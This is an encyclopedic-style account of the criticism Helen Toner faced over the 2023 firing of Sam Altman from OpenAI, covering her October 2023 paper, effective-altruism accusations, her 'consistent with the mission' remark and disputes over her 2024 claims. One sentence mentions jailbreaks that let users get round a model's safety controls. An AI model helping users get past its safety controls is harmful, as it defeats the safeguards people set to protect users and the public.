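# Criticism of Helen Toner's role in the 2023 firing of Sam Altman, and the responses

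## Before the firing: Toner's seat on the board and the dispute over her October 2023 paper

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 until November 2023. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Five days later Altman was back in his job and Toner had lost her seat. Investors, OpenAI staff and commentators have criticised her since then, some for her supposed beliefs about AI and others for how the board carried out the dismissal. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have defended her. The earliest criticism came from Altman himself, before the firing, and concerned a paper Toner had co-written.

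### The nonprofit board and the events of November 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do tasks better than most humans), benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit arm that could take money from Microsoft and other investors, but the nonprofit kept control. In 2023, the nonprofit's directors therefore controlled a business worth about $80 billion, and their duty was to the mission, not to investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board.

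This arrangement is strange for a technology company, but the directors' powers were ordinary for a charity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the general rule to a jury in May 2026, in the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman and the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his testimony that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers, choose and assess the chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony described the standard rule. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict did not resolve any questions about the firing, although several of the directors testified under oath in the case.

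OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three of them worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The three independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The company's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever joined the three independent directors to form the necessary majority of four. At the start of the year, a majority would have required five directors, because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd were still on the board.

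The four directors told Altman of his dismissal by video call at about noon, California time, on Friday 17 November, and announced minutes later that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They also took Brockman off the board, and he quit the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return, but on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday 20 November Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group to run, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the firing. The two sides reached a deal on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive the next day, without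 a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### How Toner came to the board

Toner was 31 at the time of the firing, and few people outside her field had heard of her. She graduated in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne in 2014. As a student there she came across effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement treats risk from advanced AI as a priority. She later worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on EA principles. Her work at Open Philanthropy included AI policy, and in 2017 she recommended a $1.5 million grant to UCLA's law school for research on governing advanced AI.

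Toner spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese and China's AI industry. She then helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and became its director of strategy in January 2019. Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch with $55 million over five years. Toner has worked there since and is now its interim executive director.

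Toner joined OpenAI's board through the same circle. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and once her manager, gave up his board seat in 2021 and invited her to fill it. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals. Altman welcomed the appointment at the time, saying that Toner brought "an understanding of the global AI landscape with an emphasis on safety". By December 2023, when she was interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, she had begun to distance herself from EA. The community had "changed quite a lot since 2014, as have I", she said. After Altman was fired, her critics claimed that these ties, which are documented, had decided her vote.

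### What the paper said about OpenAI and Anthropic

Toner wrote CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023, with two colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper takes up an old problem in international relations, which is that outsiders cannot see a government's or company's intentions. A promise to be careful with AI is easy to make, and it becomes believable when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The paper uses the established term "costly signals" for statements or actions that would cost the sender money, reputation or political standing to go back on.

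They distinguished four ways of incurring the cost. A government or company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the outset, for instance by building expensive facilities for testing AI systems. It can take on instalment costs, which it pays over time, for instance by agreeing to ongoing verification of its systems. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front but may later earn back. One of their examples is investing in AI models that are easier to interpret.

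Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments. One covers military AI, and the other covers the promotion of "democratic" AI that respects civil liberties. CSET's one-page summary advises policymakers to include costly signals in their planning exercises with allies and competitors, and it lists Imbrie, not Toner, as the contact. None of this reads as an attack on OpenAI. The dispute was over the third case study, which covers companies that release large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

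The three wrote there that OpenAI had drawn criticism over the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, including complaints about copyright, the working conditions of the people who label training data, and "jailbreaks", which let users get round a model's safety controls. That passage mostly reports other people's complaints, but the three then made their own comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that ChatGPT's release had created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies", which rushed out products to keep up. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* highlighted the phrase "race to the bottom" for the effect on safety that they feared. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something about as capable. The three read the delay as a costly signal of the instalment kind, presumably because Anthropic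 went without the customers it would have gained by launching earlier. They thought it showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

Toner was on OpenAI's board to oversee safety, and she had put her name to a judgement that a direct competitor had behaved better on safety than OpenAI.

### Altman's complaint and Toner's defence

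Altman confronted Toner soon after publication. In an email that the New York Times obtained and Futurism quoted, he told colleagues that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this", and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He was particularly worried about the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, which was investigating how OpenAI collected data, and he told Toner that the paper could cause problems with it. His worry was reasonable, because an agency building a case against a company would be glad to cite one of the company's directors. It is harder to say how much damage the paper did, since hardly anyone seems to have noticed it before the firing drew attention to it.

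Toner defended the paper as purely an academic piece of policy analysis. That is an accurate description, since she wrote it as a CSET researcher for readers in government, but it does not fully answer Altman's objection, which was about the effect of her name. Readers who know that an OpenAI director co-wrote the paper will give its passage on OpenAI extra weight, regardless of which institution published it.

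Sutskever, who voted with Toner to fire Altman, sided with Altman on this point. In a deposition for the Musk case on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the paper had been appropriate for a board member to write. He called it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He also said that he had discussed her leaving the board with Altman, and that "at least at one point" he had supported it. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he could recall that the paper praised Anthropic but not what it criticised. However, he had come to want Altman removed, so he had no obvious reason to favour him in this dispute.

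Toner was within her rights as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit to publish the paper, but doing so was a modest lapse of judgement and gave Altman a fair complaint. A director of an ordinary company could almost never publish a paper that compared its product decisions unfavourably with a rival's, because directors owe the company loyalty. OpenAI's directors owed theirs to its mission. If Toner believed that the race after ChatGPT was making AI less safe, saying so was compatible with that duty and arguably part of it. OpenAI also knew when it recruited her that think-tank researchers publish. Still, she could have raised her concerns privately with Altman and the other directors, which might have changed something, and left the pages on OpenAI and Anthropic to her co-authors.

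### The attempt to remove her

Altman's handling of the complaint became a bigger issue than the paper. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, published during the crisis, cited New York Times reporting that he had begun to press for Toner's removal. According to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, he approached the other directors one at a time. Some of the directors later compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one director with the false impression that another thought Toner should go.

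In May 2026, as the jury in the Musk trial watched Toner's video deposition, Field and Lopatto (2026) reported live for The Verge that Altman had told Sutskever another board member had suggested Toner resign, and that this board member said she had never said it. McCauley was the only other woman on the board, and earlier press accounts had already named her.

McCauley's view mattered because removing Toner, like removing Altman, took four of the board's six votes. Altman had his own vote and could probably count on Brockman's. Sutskever testified that he was willing for a time. The fourth vote had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo. If Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner out, he would have believed there was already a majority for removing her.

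Whether Altman misled him on purpose is less certain. McCauley's denial has reached the public through other people. In her own deposition, also played to the jury, she made the broader charge that there were "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and The Mendocino Voice's account of it doesn't mention the conversation about Toner. No document that would settle the question has come out. Altman has answered in general terms. He said in 2024 that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection of events. On the stand in 2026, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A misunderstanding is possible, since people who canvass colleagues one by one do sometimes mistake politeness for agreement. But the directors who compared notes did not see it that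 way. Altman also offered, during the talks over his return, to apologise for his behaviour toward Toner over the paper, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, but he came back without apologising.

All this gave Toner a personal motive, since Altman had tried to remove her from the board within weeks of her vote to fire him. Her vote was decisive, because without it the board could have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. The firing would also have failed if she had recused herself as a party to the dispute.

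There is good evidence, however, that the dispute over the paper did not start the move against Altman. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour led to the decision, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. Toner had an interest in giving this account, but Sutskever's testimony supports it. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, since well before the paper existed, and he later set out his case in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. He did not vote against Altman out of sympathy for Toner over the paper, which he thought close to improper, and he had at one point been ready to see her leave the board.

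## November and December 2023: the charge that Toner wanted to slow AI down

When the directors announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November, they said he had been less than candid but gave no example. Over the weekend, other people claimed that directors with ties to EA feared AI, wanted to slow it down, and had removed Altman because he was speeding it up.

EA's reputation was already poor. Two weeks before the firing, a New York jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the movement's most famous donor. According to press reports from the week of the crisis, OpenAI's leaders worried that journalists would describe them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before the firing, a senior executive wrote on an internal channel that the company needed more "independence", meaning distance from EA.

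### What investors and technologists said

Most of the early attacks named no individual director. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen, a venture capitalist, posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday after the firing. The abbreviation stands for "effective accelerationism", a play on EA's name. Its followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. Andreessen also reposted a thread begun by Matt Parlmer, head of a Michigan company, who told "doomer people" (those who fear that AI could wipe out humanity) that they had wasted their shot on a "ridiculous stunt". An anonymous account called Beff Jezos alleged a plot, writing "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." David Sacks, another venture capitalist, wanted "founders and investors who have skin in the game" to replace the board, and an ordinary corporation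 to replace the nonprofit.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the firing was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue, in a post quoted by Roberts (2023) in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", a mostly pejorative name for someone thought to want AI development slowed. Armstrong made the charge conditionally, but he also urged every talented employee to follow Altman and Brockman into any new company they started and, this time, to "eject the decels/EAs", according to Blockchain Tipsheet's *Coinbase CEO Armstrong On OpenAI Drama; FDIC's Gruenberg Under Pressure*.

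Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, made a more personal criticism in an essay published during the struggle by The Information, a technology news site. He argued that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed AI's benefits, including free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He did not name Toner, but he wrote that fancy titles could lead to a "false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate, and gave her full CSET title as his example. The Wall Street Journal treated the essay as an attack on her and counted McCauley as another target of derision from Altman's backers.

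Khosla was still criticising the board on 12 December, when he told a conference that "misinformed board members" had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). At the same event, Reid Hoffman, another early investor and a former OpenAI director, called the firing "a failure of board governance", a criticism that doesn't depend on what anyone believed.

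The press, more than the investors, linked Toner to the theory. Roberts listed her and McCauley as the directors with EA ties. The Australian news site Crikey reported a post by the technology journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources said the "key tension" was between Altman and Toner. Columbia Journalism Review's account of the coverage described Toner as "seen as a leading figure" in the EA movement. She had been an active member and had worked for its main funder, but she was not one of its leaders.

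### Whether EA explains the vote

Toner and McCauley did have ties to EA. An OpenAI spokesman told VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists", but The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* contradicted him. McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. She and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in EA.

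But firing Altman took four votes, and only two of the directors who cast them had these ties. The Daily Beast wrote that all the remaining directors had "tacit and explicit links" to EA, but D'Angelo kept his seat when Altman returned. Altman's side would be unlikely to have accepted that if they had thought D'Angelo was a zealot. Sutskever was certainly worried about AI. Roberts repeated a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not meet a human's objectives, and set it on fire. But Roberts could not say whether Sutskever counted as an effective altruist, and it was Sutskever who had brought his concerns about Altman to Toner.

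Altman had also voiced fear of AI. He told the US Senate that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", as the AI critic Gary Marcus noted in 2024 in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. Khosla, by contrast, told the December conference that the risk of sentient AI killing everyone was on a level with that of an asteroid strike, and that China was a far bigger worry. Someone who believes that will naturally think a board set up to guard against dangerous AI is acting on an unfounded fear. But this is an objection to OpenAI's design, which its investors had accepted. When the company created its for-profit arm in 2019, it asked all of them to sign terms under which the founding charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023). Employees signed the same obligation.

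Some people found a hint that Toner wanted AI to slow down in an earlier remark of hers to the Financial Times, which Crikey quoted. She had said that "outside oversight" of AI companies was important, even if they meant well, because they "stand to profit" from their systems. Oversight can slow a company down, and in the October 2023 paper she had praised Anthropic for holding back a product. It is fair to conclude that she thought some releases had come too fast. Many people who use and build AI think so too, and that view is much milder than the one Armstrong had in mind.

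The weakest part of the charge is the claim that this caution decided her vote. In the posts announcing her resignation at the end of November, Toner (2023) wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. A week later she told The Wall Street Journal that the problem had been a lack of trust and the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI". She had an obvious interest in this account and offered no details to support it. One reply to her posts, which mocked her for saying "literally nothing" in five parts, got 6,560 likes, almost as many as her own opening post. The reply was harsh, but a bare denial was unlikely to persuade people who wanted a reason.

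Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, supported her. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). This does not rule out a general disagreement on safety, and Shear was relying on what the directors told him. He had said publicly in September that he favoured slowing AI development, so his appointment did little to calm the accelerationists. But he also wrote that he was not "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Directors who opposed commercialising the models would have had no reason to give him that support.

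Some evidence supports the charge. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cited an unnamed Bloomberg source who said that Altman and the board disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which covered the 2026 trial, included the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing. Safety was therefore part of the background, and directors who could not trust Altman's word had reason to worry about it, but this does not show that they voted to slow the company down. According to reporting that Silicon UK also cited, Sutskever told staff during the crisis that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development, which is close to what Toner wrote later that month.

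The best evidence against the charge is a 2024 statement by Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Toner left. He said the WilmerHale review had found that the decision to fire Altman was not based on concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". Taylor was publicly criticising Toner at the time for continuing to discuss the firing, so he had no reason to defend her.

### The staff letter

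OpenAI's employees made a different complaint in their letter of 20 November. They told the board that the way it had fired Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all this work" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*) and undermined the mission and the company. They wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI and had produced no written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. The signers said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They did not name Toner, mention EA or accuse anyone of wanting slower progress.

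Just over 500 employees had signed the letter at first. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The widely quoted figure is 745. Murati, the first interim chief executive, was among the signatories.

The signers also had money at stake. OpenAI had been planning to let employees cash out some of their shares by selling them to outside investors, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The Information reported that the turmoil had put the sale at risk, according to Tech.co's *Why Was Sam Altman Fired?*. Altman's return was the most likely way to save it. Microsoft's promise also made it less risky to sign the threat to leave, and once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing would have been uncomfortable.

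The signers could still have been sincere. They had lost their chief executive overnight without being told why, and even someone who owned no shares could reasonably be angry about that. Sutskever, who signed after voting for the firing, testified in 2025 that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. But the number of signatures is poor evidence about Altman's honesty, because Sutskever had sent his memo only to the independent directors and most of the staff had no way of judging what was in it. The letter is much better evidence that the board had failed to explain the firing to employees it needed to keep.

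### "Consistent with the mission"

One accusation in the letter did concern Toner, though the signers directed it at the whole board. They wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", but did not say what had prompted the remark. Reporters soon identified Toner as the speaker, and her critics took the remark as proof that she would rather wreck OpenAI than let it build AI.

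Toner gave her version to The Wall Street Journal in December. She said that during the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors that the company might fall apart, which would put them in breach of their fiduciary duties (their legal obligations to the organisation). By her account, he argued that the law therefore required them to resign immediately. She took this as an "intimidation tactic" and said of the possible collapse, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Her reply startled some executives in the room. She told the newspaper she had meant that the mission did not, by definition, require OpenAI to continue to exist. She also said the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

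Sutskever's version does not mention a lawyer. He testified in October 2025 that the executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner answered that it would be consistent, and he thought she had said so "even more directly than that".

The two accounts can both be true, since executives were also present in Toner's account, and the lawyer and his clients may well have made the same point in turn. If Toner was answering the lawyer, her remark was a sound rebuttal of a legal threat, because the directors' duty was to the mission and the company's collapse would not by itself put them in breach, but it was cold if she was answering executives pleading for their company. Toner gave her account within weeks, but she was defending herself. Sutskever was under oath, but he was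 recalling the conversation almost two years later and gave only the gist. She did not say in either version that she wanted OpenAI destroyed.

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, supports her in principle. In it, OpenAI said it would try to build safe AGI itself but would also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome." Under what people at OpenAI call the merge-and-assist clause, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values and took safety seriously if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Having promised to stop competing under some conditions, OpenAI cannot also hold that its survival is always essential to its purpose.

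The promise had been in doubt for years. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, put the merge-and-assist clause at the top of a list of safety demands when OpenAI negotiated its first deal with Microsoft in 2019. He then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger, according to an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman does not remember the confrontation that followed.

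But the Charter covers a company that steps aside for a safer one, not every kind of collapse, and the one that threatened in November 2023 would probably have served the mission badly. Most of the staff were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft, where they would have continued the same work with no nonprofit board above them. The directors also held brief merger talks with Anthropic that weekend, and a merger would have been closer to the case the Charter covers. Sutskever made a similar distinction when he testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely 'No' for me".

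Toner was right about the principle but made a serious mistake in stating it to people who were deciding whether to stay. They needed to hear that the board had a plan for keeping OpenAI going without Altman, but heard instead that a director could accept losing the company. By Monday the remark was in a letter that nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed.

Marcus later defended her by distinguishing what the board preferred from what its Charter allowed in the worst case. He argued that the directors showed their preference when they gave up their seats and took Altman back rather than let the company dissolve. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Toner hoped the company would collapse.

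Altman has been kinder about the remark than most of his supporters. In a January 2025 interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #10*, he said that it was "what courage of convictions actually looks like" and that he thought she had meant it. He also said that he totally disagreed with the board's conclusions and actions, and that the board had acted from "misplaced but genuine conviction" about AGI going wrong. Though complimentary, this is a politer form of Khosla's charge, since it attributes the firing to the directors' beliefs about AI and leaves out their complaint about Altman's honesty.

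### Defenders and critics among people worried about AI

Some of the board's defenders had no connection with EA's concern about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said soon after the crisis that the board "was literally doing its job when it fired Sam". She expected his return to discourage people inside AI companies from speaking out. Several people who work on AI risk defended Toner's remark outright in online discussions. One compared her to a fire captain who reminds trainees that they may someday have to enter a burning building, and blamed OpenAI's executives for never preparing their staff for what the Charter might require.

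Another participant in those discussions thought Toner had given the wrong answer and drafted an alternative. In this version, the board would have said that it had no intention of destroying anything, that OpenAI could carry on under its existing executives, and that Altman had promised to help with the transition. If he now chose to bring the company down, that was his decision and proof that the board had been right to remove him. This answer would have made Altman responsible for a collapse without conceding anything about the mission. It might not have worked, because by then the executives had taken his side.

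Other criticism from within EA concerned the movement's part in the affair. Karnofsky, Toner's predecessor, had received the seat when Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI. One contributor to an EA discussion argued that an EA organisation had, in effect, obtained a seat on OpenAI's board, so what these directors did reflected directly on EA. This is awkward for defenders who treat the EA label as nothing but a smear, because a movement that helps put people in positions of power has to expect questions about how they use it.

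Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put millions into AI startups and nonprofits linked to EA, said in November that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He argued that the world should not rely on such schemes to work as intended. He also cited an online prediction market where traders were betting that the episode had been bad for AI risk. An EA reader agreed with Tallinn's conclusion but objected that such markets are easy to game and that their traders are unrepresentative.

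## 2024: Toner's reasons for the firing and the disputes over them

Lawyers heard Toner's reasons for firing Altman months before the public did. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who had joined when Altman returned, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI's executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. After it finished in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, and the company set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

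OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the firing, and that the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

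That last phrase is weaker than it sounds, because a board is rarely obliged to dismiss its chief executive. WilmerHale found that this board was free to keep Altman or let him go. The summary leaves open whether he had deceived the directors, which was the point in dispute. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor went a little further in a call with reporters, saying the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith", words that do not appear in the summary.

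OpenAI never released a full report, and there may not be one. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by The New Yorker, reported that the inquiry had produced nothing in writing. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical, claim-by-claim post from 2024, argued that the report could hardly have contained anything egregious, because at least five directors had presumably read it and still wanted Altman. That argument is somewhat weaker if the directors had only briefings to go on. It still has some force, because Taylor called the board's conclusion unanimous, and the board still included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

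McCauley doubted that Taylor was the right person to oversee the review. In a deposition excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), she said that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board, and that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. But Taylor and Summers later pointed out that she and Toner had been among the directors who asked them to serve.

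When the review ended, Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement wishing the new board well. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes them as saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", but they still gave no examples.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner gave some reasons for the firing on 28 May 2024, in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Her first example, which made headlines, was that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

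Altman did not deny it. He replied that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that nobody had expected what followed, and that he had talked a lot with the board about the company's release plans. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been available to software developers for about eight months. His account of the expectations is believable, since The Atlantic had reported that the highest guess in an employee betting pool on ChatGPT's first-week user count was 100,000.

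Other people also made the point about GPT-3.5. Marcus replied that developers had been given a tool for building other software, while ChatGPT was a product for the general public, and that the board should have known it was coming. He is right that the two are different. The launch added little technical risk because GPT-3.5 was already available, but a nonprofit's directors might reasonably expect to hear that their company is about to offer the public a chatbot, even one that the staff think few people will use.

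The sceptical post accepted that Toner's claim was true but said it would be serious only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board. The closest evidence of one came from Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified in 2026 that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally.

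Zilis is not an independent witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times reports in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. One of OpenAI's lawyers also mocked her on the stand for remembering messages she had not recalled in her deposition. The phrase "entire board" can't be literally true, since Altman and Brockman were on it. However, she sent Altman a warm message of support after his firing, so she was not simply an old enemy.

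Even if her testimony is accurate, it describes a complaint made after the launch, when ChatGPT had become a "massive thing", so it does not show that Altman broke an existing rule. It does make it harder to argue that directors cared about the launch only once they needed reasons for firing him. Toner's own testimony was less dramatic than her line on the podcast. She said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". The launch supports the charge that Altman communicated poorly, but it is weak evidence that he lied.

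### The Startup Fund

As her next example, Toner said Altman "didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund", a venture fund for young AI companies, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Nobody disputes that Altman owned the fund. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to get started and was always meant to be temporary. By April he no longer owned it. The company also said that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund, and Altman testified in 2026 that he had never received money from it. According to Lopatto and Field, he had been general partner, the person who legally controls a fund, because he was the only senior executive without OpenAI equity, and appointing anyone else would have caused a tax problem.

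This explains reasonably well why the fund was in his name, but not why the board had to find out by accident. Toner said in her deposition that guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and its possible conflicts with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board about it, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman was the owner. They first worried about fairness to the investors, who might not share in the gains from engineering help OpenAI was giving to companies in the fund. They asked only afterward whether Altman still counted as independent.

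Toner's statement that Altman constantly claimed to have no financial interest is less well supported. The sceptical post reports a search for a public statement to that effect, which found only narrower ones, such as Altman's remark to the Senate in 2023 that "I have no equity in OpenAI." Marcus thought this amounted to much the same claim, since Altman had added that he was paid enough for health insurance. The two claims are not quite the same, because a person can have a financial interest without owning shares directly. Altman may also have said more to the directors in private, but Toner has not produced a record of it.

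Toner was right about the failure to disclose, but she has not proved that Altman profited. The failure was real whether or not he profited, because the directors had to decide if he was independent and could not do that without knowing about the fund.

### Safety reviews

Toner's third claim in the interview was the vaguest. She said that "on multiple occasions" Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so that the directors could not tell how well these were working. She did not name the processes or the occasions. The sceptical post could say only that this might be a big deal.

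In a deposition used as trial evidence, McCauley agreed that three incidents involving safety reviews had contributed to the firing. Altman had said that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and the directors presumably came to doubt this, since they counted it against him. He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the panel's review. He had also wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. McCauley said the board had seen screenshots relating to this last incident.

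Murati testified about a similar claim. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety panel. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No." This is much better evidence than Toner could offer in 2024, because Altman made the statement to Murati herself. Murati had also wanted him back in November 2023, so she had not been trying to get rid of him.

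The danger was probably small. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had released the model in India through its Bing search engine, and that it did not pose a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent, because she wanted OpenAI to follow its safety procedures reliably before it had more powerful models to release, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Toner did not think highly of the procedures, and testified that the panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But a board with few ways of checking on a company depends on accurate reports about the safety checks that exist. Although this example got less attention than the one about Twitter, it bears more directly than any other she gave on the podcast on whether the board could do its job.

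### The two executives

Toner also said that in October 2023 two executives had told the board they couldn't trust Altman. She said they used the phrase "psychological abuse", said he was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, and sent screenshots and documents showing him "lying and being manipulative". She added that they had since tried to minimise what they had said.

The New York Times had already reported that Murati and Sutskever took concerns to the board. Both issued carefully worded denials through their lawyers. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had approached the board "categorically false". Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the directors to get Altman fired or had supported their decision. Murati told staff that individual directors had asked her for feedback about Altman and that she had told them only what he already knew.

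Sutskever's denial is no longer credible, because he wrote the 52-page memo and Toner testified that he had approached her. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her, set executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear, which fits Toner's description of what the board heard. But she called her criticism "completely management related" and faulted the board for not following "a process that could be trusted". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". Murati may well have told the directors that Altman was a bad manager without expecting them to fire him for it. Toner's claim that both executives thought Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI is therefore well supported for Sutskever but unproven for Murati.

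Nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, which is odd if two of their most senior colleagues distrusted him. Toner gave two explanations. She said staff had heard that the only alternative to Altman's immediate return, with a new board he had picked, was the company's destruction, when other outcomes were possible. She also said many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics.

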